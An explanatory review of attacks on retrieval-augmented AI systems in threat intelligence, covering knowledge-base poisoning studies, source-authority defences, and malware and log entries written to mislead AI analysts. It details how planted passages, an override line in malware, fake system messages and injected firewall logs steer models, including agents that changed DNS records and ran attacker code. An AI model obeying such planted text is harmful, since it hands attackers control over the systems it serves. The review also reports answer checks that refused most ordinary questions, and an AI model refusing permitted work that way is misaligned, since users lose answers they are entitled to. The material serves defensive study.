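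### Results in knowledge bases of millions

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three standard datasets. For each question, they planted five passages and had the system retrieve five. The success rates below are for PaLM 2, a Google model.

| Dataset | Genuine passages | Correct answers before the attack | Success without retriever access | Success with retriever access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
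| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 94% |
| MS MARCO (web documents) | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 90% |

Without access to the retriever, the attack's success rate ranged from 88% to 99% across the eight models tested, including GPT-4. Access to the retriever's parameters helped little, so keeping the choice of embedding model secret would be weak protection.

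The size of the knowledge base also offered little protection. Five passages among 2.7 million, about 0.0002% of the total, were enough because a passage competes for retrieval only with others on the same subject.

The share of planted passages among those retrieved mattered much more. When one of the five retrieved passages was planted, the attack succeeded for 44–54% of questions, depending on the dataset. With three it succeeded for 78–84%, and with all five for 99–100%. When the system retrieved 50 passages and the attacker still planted only five, success on HotpotQA fell to 41%, but the model had to process ten times as much text.

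These figures slightly overstate the attack's success. The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the target answer appeared anywhere in the output. Some planted passages placed their claim "in an alternate universe", and GPT-4 sometimes repeated that qualification and then gave the correct answer. When the researchers judged the answers by reading them, the success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. The rate was also lower, at 52–72%, against an agent that could search several times before answering. All eight models are now several generations old.

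### Attacks with a single passage

Five passages about one obscure question might look suspicious, so later researchers tried to use fewer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) both limited the attacker to one passage per question.

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote the single passage as a story that begins with the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. In an example about the cast of a 1995 film, newly catalogued studio contracts supposedly correct an old error. The story gives the model a reason to discount genuine passages as out of date. This could be especially persuasive in threat intelligence, where addresses change hands and analysts revise their conclusions. The endorsements exist only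 in the passage's own text, so they don't give it the source authority that some defences try to measure.

Lu and colleagues tested four small models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. The attack succeeded 86–91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS MARCO. PoisonedRAG, restricted to one passage per question, succeeded 22–46% of the time in the same tests.

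The higher figures come from very small knowledge bases. The one for Natural Questions held 115–127 genuine passages, and the researchers added 100 planted ones, one for each question, so nearly half of the knowledge base was false. On average, 47% of the passages the model received were planted, most of them for other questions. MS MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, is a better guide. There the system retrieved a planted passage for 66% of questions, and the attack almost always worked when it did.

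Small differences between the scores mean little, because results varied between runs with the same settings. ToxicRAG's success rate against Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions was 88% in one run and 71% in another.

### A falsehood divided between two passages

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the false claim between two planted passages. In its example, the question is who won the 2018 football World Cup, and the correct answer is France. One passage claims that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament, and the other claims that the same team won both that tournament and the 2018 World Cup. Neither passage names Argentina as the World Cup winner, but a model that combines them will reach that conclusion.

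A security version might use one report that describes an old update service as harmless and another that claims the service has moved to update-portal.example. Neither report calls update-portal.example safe. Zou and colleagues presented the generation condition as necessary for each planted passage, but this attack works even though neither passage produces the target answer alone. A reviewer who checks the passages one at a time could miss the connection.

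Zhang and colleagues planted two passages per question and had the system retrieve ten. The attack succeeded between 80% and 90% of the time on all three datasets against Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Grok 4 Fast. Against the much smaller Llama 2 7B, it succeeded 46% of the time on Natural Questions. They concluded that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable, because the model has to connect the two claims. This is plausible, but these models also differ in many other ways.

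The divided claim alone worked for 28–66% of questions. The rest of the attack's success came from short additions that presented one passage as verified and told the model to apply the link stated in the other. Because the second addition is an instruction to the model, the full attack combines knowledge-base poisoning with prompt injection. Each passage also had the target question as its subject line and the question's keywords as tags, so only the main text looks unrelated to the question.

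The additions also meant the attack took more work to prepare. Finding them required 40 calls to the target model for each of the 100 questions, or 4,000 in total, plus about two more per question for final adjustments. PoisonedRAG and ToxicRAG need no access to that model.

### Altered attack descriptions in a security tool

All of these tests used general-knowledge questions. *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta, 2025) describes an attack on a research tool that analyses intrusions into networks of connected devices such as cameras and sensors. A conventional classifier first labels suspicious traffic with a type of attack. The system then fetches a description of that attack type and the specifications of the device that will carry out the defence. ChatGPT-5 Thinking uses these and measurements of the traffic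 to explain the attack and recommend countermeasures.

The researchers tried to weaken the tool's answers by changing a few words in its descriptions:

1. They had ChatGPT-5 Instant write 30 versions of each of 18 attack descriptions.
2. They used these to train BERT, a much smaller language model, to recognise the attack type from the text. It was right 97% of the time.
3. A program called TextFooler replaced influential words in the original descriptions with near-synonyms until BERT chose the wrong type.
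4. They replaced the originals in the knowledge base with the altered versions.

They intended the changes to preserve the meaning, but whether they did is debatable for technical terms. The five substitutions in the description of port scanning, where an attacker probes a machine for open services, included replacing "ports" with "interfaces", which are different things to a network engineer. After these substitutions, BERT classified the text as a description of vulnerability scanning.

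With the altered description, ChatGPT-5 Thinking still identified the unusual traffic, but it discussed exposed interfaces and did not clearly connect the evidence to port scanning. It no longer recommended a tool made specifically to detect port scans, and it did not give full configuration details for some of its other suggestions.

The researchers scored the answers out of ten:

- Analysis of the attack and understanding of the threat: 3 points
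- Quality and practicality of the countermeasures: 3 points
- Technical depth and security awareness: 2 points
- Clarity, structure and justification: 2 points

The three authors acted as the human experts. Eight language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also judged the answers. The averages cover 28 attack classes from two collections of network traffic.

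| Traffic collection | Judges | Original descriptions | Altered descriptions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | Language models | 9.85 | 9.23 | 0.62 |
| Edge-IIoTset | Authors | 9.73 | 8.69 | 1.04 |
| CICIoT2023 | Language models | 9.69 | 8.62 | 1.07 |
| CICIoT2023 | Authors | 9.67 | 8.43 | 1.24 |

A loss of about one point in ten is modest, and the altered answers still scored well. One likely reason is that the prompt still named the attack type and included the traffic measurements, so the description was only part of the evidence. The poisoning made the advice less specific, but it did not make the model call an attack harmless or give an answer the attacker had chosen.

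Even this modest loss is uncertain. The authors judged an attack they had designed, and the instructions for the eight language-model judges always listed the answer based on the original description first. The quality of a model's answers can also vary when the prompt is identical. Scoring a second set of answers based on the original descriptions would have shown how much of the loss was ordinary variation. All eight models gave lower average scores after the attack, but they judged the same pairs of answers, so their agreement does not rule out ordinary variation.

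### Writing to the knowledge base

The attacks make different demands on the attacker.

| Attack | Change to the knowledge base | Must foresee the question | Must query the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Add five passages per question | Yes | No |
| ToxicRAG | Add one passage per question | Yes | No |
| InceptionRAG | Add two passages per question | Yes | Yes |
| Altered attack descriptions | Replace existing entries | No | No |

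They all assume that the attacker can write to the knowledge base. Zou and colleagues suggest malicious Wikipedia edits, false news stories, hostile websites and insiders as possible routes. Lu and colleagues leave open whether any real system gives an attacker such access.

How easily an outsider can plant text in a security assistant's knowledge base depends on the assistant's sources. If it takes in open material, the outsider may need only a website or a MISP membership, but altering a catalogue such as MITRE ATT&CK would require getting past expert reviewers. One report added to an open source would attract little attention, but five similar reports about the same domain might be noticed.

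Replacing existing entries is much harder. The intrusion-analysis tool has a short, fixed set of descriptions that outsiders have no reason to edit. An attacker would need to get an insider's help, break in, or control whoever supplies the descriptions. Someone with that much access could make far more damaging changes, although a few altered words might go unnoticed for longer.

### Foreseeing the question

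Attackers on a company's network can largely determine what its analysts will ask, whereas the questions strangers ask a general-purpose chatbot are hard to guess. An attacker who registers update-portal.example and uses it in an attack knows that the domain may appear in an alert and that an analyst may then ask about it. The attacker can publish a false report before the attack begins, when few genuine passages mention the domain. In Zou's tests, planted passages had to compete with genuine ones that often contained the right answer, so a new domain could be an easier target. A well-known malware family would be harder because many genuine reports already describe it.

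The attacker does not need to predict the exact wording of a question. When Zou and colleagues rephrased the target questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. When Zhang and colleagues rephrased their questions, the system still retrieved both planted passages 99.9% of the time, but they did not report how often its answers were wrong.

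An attacker who wrongly guesses the subject of users' questions wastes the effort. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 unrelated questions, passages planted without access to the retriever appeared in the results for 0.3% of the questions and changed none of the answers. The lack of effect on unrelated questions also helps the attacker, because users who ask them will not notice that anything is wrong.

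Some attacks don't require the attacker to predict a particular question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 papers on attacks, including some on data theft. In 33 of them the attacker had fixed targets, and in 31 the attacker sought a broader effect, such as changing answers to unknown future questions about a topic. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) reports that one planted rule corrupted the context given to a military mission-planning model in 85% of cases, even though the attacker did not know the operators' questions. But the knowledge base held only about 60 rules, since the planted one made up 1.6% of it. A planted passage is far more likely to be retrieved by chance from a knowledge base that small than from a large archive of threat reports.

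### From factual questions to security judgements

Most questions in these experiments have one short correct answer, while an analyst often wants a judgement, such as whether a domain is safe to allow. In the closest test, Zou and colleagues had a model decide whether retrieved passages supported a claim, refuted it or did not settle the matter. Without access to the retriever, PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's chosen wrong verdict for 97% of claims. However, the model had only the retrieved text, while a security assistant may also have logs that contradict a false report.

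The researchers also placed the false passages in their own test systems, so their success rates do not account for the chance that a real platform would reject a planted report or that an analyst would check the answer before acting on it.

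## RAGRank and RAG-H, two defences tested on threat reports

PoisonedRAG works because the retriever ranks passages by how well they fit the question, and an attacker can write a passage that fits. Two defences designed for threat intelligence also take the source into account. RAGRank favours documents that later documents build on. RAG-H uses a similar score, but also checks documents before they enter the knowledge base and requires human approval for important actions. In its main security test, RAGRank turned a false answer into no answer. RAG-H also declined to answer many questions, but its published results do not show how many false answers this prevented.

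### Authority from inferred citations

*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method first released as RAGRank in October 2025 and later renamed. The researchers chose to score sources instead of looking for suspicious wording because a report on a new threat often contains information that appears nowhere else, so a filter has nothing to compare it with, and because attackers can easily imitate the style of a threat report.

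Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, deleted the target question from the start of PoisonedRAG's planted passages and changed nothing else. RAGuard, a wording filter, then missed 76% of the passages, up from 19%. The retriever still found 93% of the edited passages.

RAGRank starts by building a graph of which documents support which. It can use explicit citations, and it also infers citations that the writers did not make. Gemma 2-27B, a Google language model, compares pairs of passages whose cosine similarity is above 0.5. The model lists the factual claims in each passage and scores the pair between 0 and 1 for how much the later passage builds on the earlier one. Citations can only run from a newer document to an older one. A third technique uses a smaller model to check whether a claim in one document implies a claim in another.

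The method then applies PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages by the links between them. A document's score is

PR(d) = (1 − β)/N + β · Σ PR(c)/L(c),

where N is the number of documents, the sum runs over every document c that cites d, and L(c) is the number of documents that c cites. Jia and colleagues set β to 0.85. Every document gets a small basic score, and each citation passes on part of the citing document's own score. A citation from a well-supported report is therefore worth more than one from an obscure blog.

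Suppose that a vendor report builds on a government advisory, and a news article builds on both. An attacker adds a post that no other document cites. With the basic score set to 1, the results are:

| Document | Cited by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Government advisory | Vendor report, news article | 1 + 0.85 × (1.425 + 0.5) ≈ 2.64 |
| Vendor report | News article | 1 + 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 1.43 |
| News article | None | 1.00 |
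| Planted post | None | 1.00 |

The advisory easily outranks the planted post, but so far the genuine news article does no better than the post.

RAGRank makes two adjustments that can help new documents. The first is a time decay of 1% a month, which reduces the advantage old documents have from collecting citations for longer. If the decay compounds, a two-year-old document keeps about 79% of its score. The second is author credibility, which gives a new report credit for its author's earlier work, averaged over all the authors if there are several. In the example, this would raise the news article above the planted post if the article's author had a good record and the attacker had none.

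An inferred citation is limited evidence that the cited report is accurate. Gemma is instructed to give the top score to a text that "clearly continues, modifies, or directly applies" earlier findings, so a report that corrects an earlier report's mistake could raise the earlier report's authority. A vendor that copies another vendor's false verdict could also raise the authority of the original report.

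### Shortlisting by similarity, then ranking by authority

Authority alone would be a poor way to choose passages, because a respected report on the wrong subject does not help an analyst. RAGRank therefore selects passages in two passes:

1. Shortlist the 2k passages most similar to the question.
2. Keep the k passages on the shortlist with the highest authority.

For example, let k = 2 and suppose the knowledge base contains these five passages, with invented scores:

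| Passage | Similarity | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Planted post 1 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Planted post 2 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Vendor report | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Government advisory | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Encyclopedia page on another subject | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Ordinary top-k retrieval would give the model the two planted posts. The two-pass rule shortlists the first four passages, then keeps the advisory and the vendor report. The encyclopedia page has the highest authority but is not on the shortlist.

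An attacker can still fill the shortlist. With k = 5, ten planted passages that all outrank the genuine ones would leave the second pass with nothing else to choose. As another safeguard against this, RAGRank gives the model the authority scores and tells it to distrust documents that score poorly.

### A blog post published before the attack

Jia and colleagues tested the attack in the earlier update-portal.example scenario, using a fictional blog post that calls a future attack domain harmless. In the post, the security chief of an invented company says that a team investigated alerts about the domain and found that a browser extension used it to fetch updates. The post recommends suppressing further alerts.

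The post also stated that none of 98 scanners on VirusTotal had flagged the domain. In a real attack this could easily be true, since scanners have little reason to flag a domain before anyone has misused it. A reader who checked the claim would then find it accurate and might trust the rest of the post more.

The researchers then asked the system about the domain with and without authority scores.

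| | Without authority | With authority |
|---|---|---|
| Top document | Planted post | A legitimate document |
| Its similarity to the question | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Its authority | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Answer | Benign | Unknown |

Without RAGRank's scores, one planted post was enough to make the model wrongly clear the domain. With them, the model answered that the most relevant documents had low authority and that it did not know whether the domain was linked to an attack. The researchers did not expect any genuine document to mention the new domain, so the legitimate document ranked first probably gave the model no information about it.

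"Unknown" is still a much better answer than "benign" for an analyst with an open alert, because it gives them a reason to keep investigating. But the system might well have discounted a published warning about the same domain too, if it came from an honest researcher with no track record.

### Questions about known groups and general subjects

Jia and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could overwhelm established information with many false passages. They collected about 300 excerpts from sources such as security companies, Reuters and Wikipedia, wrote five questions about known hacking groups, and planted ten false passages for each question. One question asked which country Cozy Bear, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence, was affiliated with. The planted passages pointed to China, but the model relied on Wikipedia and answered correctly.

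The model gave the right answer to four of the five questions. For the fifth, the first pass retrieved only planted passages, and the model declined to give a conclusive answer because none of them had enough authority. A score that comes from outside the retrieved passages can therefore help even when all of them are planted. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested a detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores. It stopped 59 of 60 answers containing the attacker's claim when one retrieved passage was planted, but none when all five were.

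Five questions are too few to estimate how often RAGRank would fail. An attack that worked 45% of the time would fail on all five about 5% of the time. Cozy Bear is also famous enough that the model could have learned the answer in training. Jia and colleagues describe the cases as illustrative.

The larger test used MS MARCO, the collection of web documents that Zou and colleagues also used. RAGRank improved the model's accuracy on poisoned data by about 10–15% in most cases. MS MARCO has no authors or dates, so time decay and author credibility did not contribute to this gain. The result is stronger evidence than the five security questions that support from other documents can help. However, web documents differ from threat reports, which often concern domains or malware that nobody has described before.

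The method also depends on the model following the authority scores. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting statements from invented sources. The models generally preferred a government body or newspaper to an individual or social media account, but repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse this preference. Most models rarely declined to answer, even when they were allowed to and had no way to resolve the conflict. Ten planted passages with low scores could therefore still sway a model through repetition if enough of them survived the second pass.

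### New reports and attackers with a reputation

RAGRank's most serious weakness for threat intelligence is that it gives little authority to the first report of an attack if the report's author is also new to the collection, because there are no later reports to support it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the same property suppresses planted documents, and that first reports matter most in this field. They did not measure how often RAGRank suppresses genuine reports. This omission is common, since Kumar and Sahaym found that 12 of 21 published evaluations of RAG defences gave no false-positive rate for the settings the defence would use.

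Scoring authors by credibility favours established researchers, but it also favours an attacker who builds a reputation with accurate reports before publishing a false one. An attacker could also put a respected author's name on a false report, and the score would be misleading unless the system verified who wrote it.

An attacker could also plant supporting documents. In the earlier example, two later posts that cite only the planted post would raise its score to 1 + 2 × 0.85 = 2.70, just above the government advisory's 2.64. Ten such posts would raise it to 9.5. Real collections are larger and their main reports have more support, but posts take little effort to write. Jia and colleagues did not test this attack because they assumed that the attacker would not try to manipulate the scores.

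They also warn that an attacker could make a genuine document appear to support a false one that contradicts it. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) describes a similar attack on systems that store facts as a graph. In its example, the attacker plants a passage claiming that the Stuxnet malware switched from one technique to another after a certain date. Because the passage is worded as an update, the system need not treat it as contradicting the original information.

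Jia and colleagues suggest letting authority start only from a small set of verified authors, or requiring support from several authors. Under the first rule, posts by unknown people would start with no authority to pass on, so ten such posts would help the attacker no more than one. But an unknown researcher's report would also have no authority until a trusted author built on it, which worsens the problem with first reports. Requiring support from several authors helps only if they are different people who reached their conclusions separately.

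### RAG-H's checks from entry to action

RAGRank scores documents that are already in the knowledge base. Ceraku (2026), in *RAG-H*, proposes controls that begin earlier and continue after the model has answered. Ceraku, a security engineer at the French technology company Thales, designed them for SOCs:

1. **Entry.** The system verifies any digital signature, checks the document's format and dates, looks for embedded instructions and considers the source's reputation. It combines these into a trust score, then rejects documents with low trust, admits those with medium trust under a low-confidence label, and admits the rest normally.
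2. **Retrieval.** A support graph gives each document a credibility score, using evidence such as citations, confirmed indicators that documents share and consistent claims. Analysts' decisions to confirm or reject documents change the reputation of their sources. RAG-H then applies RAGRank's two-pass rule.
3. **Generation.** Fixed rules delete lines that look like instructions to the model and leave the rest of the document in place.
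4. **Operation.** The system blocks automatic action and refers the case to an analyst if its overall trust score is too low or if it has found a contradiction.

A signature shows who issued a document and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether its contents are true. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) tested signature checks on 500 Wikipedia passages. The checks stopped unsigned and forged documents, but insiders with valid signatures succeeded 8% of the time, or 11% when they adapted to the defence, the same as with no defence. The test was small and simulated the signatures, but a stolen signing key or a dishonest employee would cause the same problem in a real system.

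RAG-H's middle band is weaker than quarantine, because the assistant can still retrieve a labelled document and use it in an answer. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave several open-weight models a task with enough reliable evidence to choose the right action, then added a statement that favoured a different one. The models' support for the right action fell by 2.08 on a log-odds scale when the statement was marked as trusted, and by 1.10, about half as much, when the same statement was marked as untrusted. These shifts often left the chosen action unchanged, but a system has to keep an unchecked document out of the prompt to prevent it from having any influence.

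Deleting instruction-like lines addresses prompt injection but does not remove false claims. Jia's fictional blog post could mislead a model without giving it any instructions. An attacker may also find a phrasing that the fixed rules do not cover, and the rules might delete lines that a genuine report about prompt injection quotes as examples.

The system logs explanations automatically, requires an analyst's approval for recommendations, and requires both approval and enough evidence for critical actions such as blocking an address or isolating a computer. These rules protect well against false alarms, because a person must approve a block before it cuts off a harmless supplier. They may do less against false clearances. If the system labels a malicious domain harmless, it proposes no action that needs approval, so the case reaches an analyst only if the trust score is low enough.

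### Results for RAG-H

Ceraku compared RAG-H with an ordinary RAG system on 100 automatically generated questions, using GPT-4o-mini and retrieving five documents for each question. The documents came from MITRE and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with poisoned ones added. The paper's abstract and conclusion give the size of this collection as 300 documents, 90 of them poisoned, but its description of the experiment gives 200–500.

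The median share of poisoned documents among those retrieved fell modestly, from about 0.6 to about 0.4. If 90 of the 300 documents were poisoned, choosing five at random would give an average share of 0.3, so the defended system still retrieved poisoned documents more often than chance. In the PoisonedRAG tests, which used different models and questions, even one planted passage among five often changed the answer, so two poisoned documents in five could still do considerable harm.

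The entry checks evidently did not keep the poisoned documents out, and the paper does not report how many they rejected. The clean collection never contained poisoned documents, so none would have appeared in its results even without the checks. Ceraku nevertheless treats their absence as confirmation that the checks had removed them.

According to the abstract, the paper also reports results for a "Poison Impact Rate", and the conclusion attributes most of the reduction in this rate to the entry and retrieval controls. But the paper neither defines the rate nor gives a value for it. The experiments compare the complete defence with no defence, so they cannot show how much each control contributed.

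RAG-H answered faster overall than the ordinary system. Its extra retrieval checks took only milliseconds, and it saved more time than that by stopping early and returning short refusals. The lower latency does not include the time an analyst needs to handle the referred cases.

Accuracy was lower with RAG-H on both the clean and the poisoned collections, and poisoning reduced it more sharply than it did for the ordinary system. Ceraku counted every refusal as a wrong answer and attributes the loss to deliberate abstention. That may be right, but accuracy alone cannot confirm it. Consider three systems that each receive 100 questions (the numbers are invented):

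| System | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Useful abstention | 40 | 5 | 55 | 11% |
| Poor abstention | 40 | 35 | 25 | 47% |

The last two systems have the same accuracy, but only one gives answers that are safer to rely on. Readers could tell which one RAG-H resembles only if Ceraku reported refusals and wrong answers separately.

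Ceraku describes the work as a controlled proof of concept. It used simulated analyst feedback, and no attacker adapted to the defence. The results support the claim that source checks can reduce the number of poisoned documents retrieved, but they don't establish that RAG-H protects a SOC from false answers.

### The cost of abstention

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports the numbers missing from the RAG-H study, but for UK building regulations instead of threat intelligence. One defence, a document filter, accepted text only from files that were on an approved list and had matching hashes. Another, an answer check, withheld an answer if a separate model could not confirm it from the cited evidence. The tests used 72 questions targeted by an attacker and 78 untargeted ones, each run three times.

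| Defence | Attack success | Targeted questions refused | Targeted questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Document filter | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Answer check | 5% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Both | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |

Using both defences gave the lowest attack success rate, but the system then answered only about a third of ordinary questions correctly. The filter alone let slightly more attacks succeed but was far more useful. The answer check never found a contradiction in the main test. It refused true answers as well as false ones because it could not confirm them.

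Asking a model to be careful does not reliably replace a refusal rule. Dahal and Xiong added a warning about unreliable evidence to the prompt of a small Llama model. With one planted passage, the share of answers endorsing the attacker's claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions.

He's document filter is strong evidence for checking provenance, but its small effect on accuracy with clean data depends partly on the subject. Building regulations come from a known publisher and change slowly, so an approved list can cover nearly everything a user needs. A threat-intelligence team receives reports from many sources every day, and the filter excludes each new report, true or false, until someone approves it. The effect also depends on the setup, since the same filter with a different graph setting reduced accuracy on clean data by 32 percentage points.

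He also tested what happens when a genuine document is missing from the approved list. The system correctly answered 3 of 20 questions about a new amendment when it did not have the amendment, 16 when the amendment was on the list, and 17 when the system had processed the amendment but the filter should have blocked it. The filter did not seem to reduce accuracy because it had not fully worked. It removed the amendment's passages, but the system had already used the amendment to write descriptions for its knowledge graph, and those descriptions were passed to the model. The amendment's wording reached the model this way for 14 of the 16 questions where He could trace it.

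Planted text took the same route in He's attack tests. A SOC that quarantines a suspicious report therefore also has to hold back any summaries, graph entries and other text its system derived from it. The simplest way to do this is to check the report before the system processes it.

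## Malware and alerts written to mislead AI analysts

RAG-H can reject a suspicious report before it enters the knowledge base, but an assistant that investigates attacks also has to read files and logs that attackers wrote. Since 2025, some malware authors have added text to their files that does nothing on the victim's computer and is meant only for a language model. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, calls such tricks "AI-analysis evasion". Attackers have tried them in real malware, but the documented successes all come from researchers' tests.

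### A failed instruction in Skynet

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded to VirusTotal a Windows malware program that its author had named Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a passage in the code that instructed any model reading it to ignore its previous instructions and reply that it had found no malware.

The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the planted instruction and continued the analysis. According to Check Point's *AI Evasion* (2025), the company's own AI analysis system flagged the file as malicious and identified the attempted prompt injection. The planted instruction may even have made the file easier to detect, since a legitimate program has little reason to contain one.

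Skynet also looked unfinished. It checked whether it was running in a sandbox and set up a Tor client, but it printed the collected files to the screen instead of sending them to anyone. Check Point could only guess at the author's motive. The sample shows that somebody tried the idea, but not that criminals were relying on it.

### Invented error messages in macOS.Gaslight

A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a much more capable program for Apple computers. It can steal browser data and a copy of the user's stored passwords, and it lets its operator run commands on the machine. It also contains 38 fake system messages about an expired login, a lack of memory or disk space, and repeated failed operations. The markers around these messages imitate those an analysis tool might use to separate its own instructions from the file it is examining, so a model could mistake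 the messages for reports from its own software.

SentinelLABS concluded that the messages were meant to make a model abandon, shorten or refuse the analysis. Unlike Skynet's author, the developers did not ask for a favourable verdict. They gain only a delay if a tool passes every unfinished analysis to a person, but a tool that treats the lack of a warning as a sign of safety will wrongly clear the file.

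SentinelLABS reported no test of the messages against any analysis tool, so their effect is unknown. No static scanner on VirusTotal flagged the file when the report came out, but this doesn't show whether the messages work, because they target language models. Apple's built-in protection recognised the file, but only by its exact hash. SentinelLABS linked the malware to North Korean activity with high confidence, and it associates the family of Apple detection rules that caught the file with the same activity.

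### Comments meant to trigger a refusal

ESET found a simpler trick in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The group had added a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. Comments are notes in the code that the computer skips when it runs the script. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and concluded that the group wanted to trigger a model's safety rules, so that the model would refuse to continue before reaching the malicious code. That code downloaded a program the group uses to install further malware.

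ESET did not name any tool that the comment had stopped or report any tests. It took the comment as a sign that the group expected the target to use AI in its defences. This is plausible because the group had checked for popular analysis programs in other recent attacks. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so the group could have included it without knowing anything about the target's defences.

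The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier use of the same idea in June 2026, when attackers put text about biological and nuclear weapons into Python packages that other developers download. The security company Socket warned that this could derail tools that give a model the beginning of a file without clearly marking it as untrusted.

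ESET lists two related tricks. One package contained an instruction to report it as clean. Another repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would reach its text limit before the malicious part.

### Instructions stored in trusted alerts

An analyst expects a malware sample to be hostile, but may trust an alert from the company's own firewall even though an outsider wrote part of it. Tenet Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection against rogue AI agents, demonstrated an attack on this trust at the DEF CON security conference on 9 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) and SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describe how it works against customers of Cloudflare, which filters traffic to websites:

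1. The attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's firewall will block. The field that normally identifies the visitor's browser contains planted text that resembles a security scanner's finding.
2. The firewall blocks the request and records it word for word.
3. An analyst asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests.
4. The agent accepts the finding as real and "fixes" it by changing the domain's DNS records, which direct its web and email traffic. The traffic now goes to the attacker.
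5. The agent reports that it has resolved the problem.

The firewall worked correctly and its log was accurate, as were many of the logs of forged scans from Tor relays. The damage occurred because an agent could both read the log and change the DNS records.

According to SC Media, the attack worked 90% of the time against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. Neither magazine gives the number of attempts. If Tenet made ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to almost 100%.

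Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare setup, including six confirmed members of the Fortune 500. Infosecurity Magazine states that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable, but that figure seems to come from the shares that use Cloudflare (42%) and the monitoring service Datadog (48%). Many of these companies may not let an agent read the logs and act on them.

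Tenet also attacked Datadog and Sentry, a service that collects software errors. Both give websites keys for submitting error reports, and these keys are often publicly visible. Tenet found more than 2,700 Datadog keys and nearly 2,400 Sentry keys. An outsider with a key can submit a false error with a harmful "fix". In the Datadog test, Claude Code ran the attacker's program and exposed cloud passwords and other secrets.

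The Sentry attack passed through two AI systems. Sentry's agent, Seer, read the false error and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent then relied on that conclusion and ran the attacker's program. Antivirus vendors made a similar mistake when they copied one another's verdicts.

SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that Tenet also used one AI agent to devise an attack on another. Each time the target refused, its explanation revealed wording it would accept. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) reports that all the reported GhostJacking attacks were controlled laboratory tests.

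### Planted entries in a log summariser

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes a larger test on a RAG system that summarises security logs. The testers used the same browser field as Tenet to hide an instruction meant to make the summary direct its reader to the attacker's email address. They then asked the system to summarise suspicious logins and attempts to access restricted files.

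The tests used five small open models and varied both the number of logs and the form of the planted text. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs, or 16.1%. Each percentage in the table comes from 250 runs.

| Logs in the batch | One planted entry | Repeated planted entries | One entry disguised as a security event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (not retrieved) |
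| 100 | 0% (not retrieved) | 1.2% | 0% |

Two of the nine conditions produced 290 of the 362 successes, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of conditions the testers chose. A company should not read it as its own level of risk. Small batches are realistic, though, because analysts often narrow a search to a few suspicious events.

In two conditions, the system never retrieved the planted entry, so the models could not follow it. Leaving out those 500 runs raises the success rate to 362/1,750, or about 21%. In two other conditions, the system retrieved the entry every time but no model followed it, so, as with PoisonedRAG, retrieval alone was not enough for the attack to succeed.

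Repeating the command in the log entries weakened the attack in the smallest batch, whereas PoisonedRAG worked better when more of the retrieved passages were planted. The difference may arise because PoisonedRAG's passages make a false claim, which can seem better supported when several passages repeat it. The testers suggest that the models treated the repeated commands as noise.

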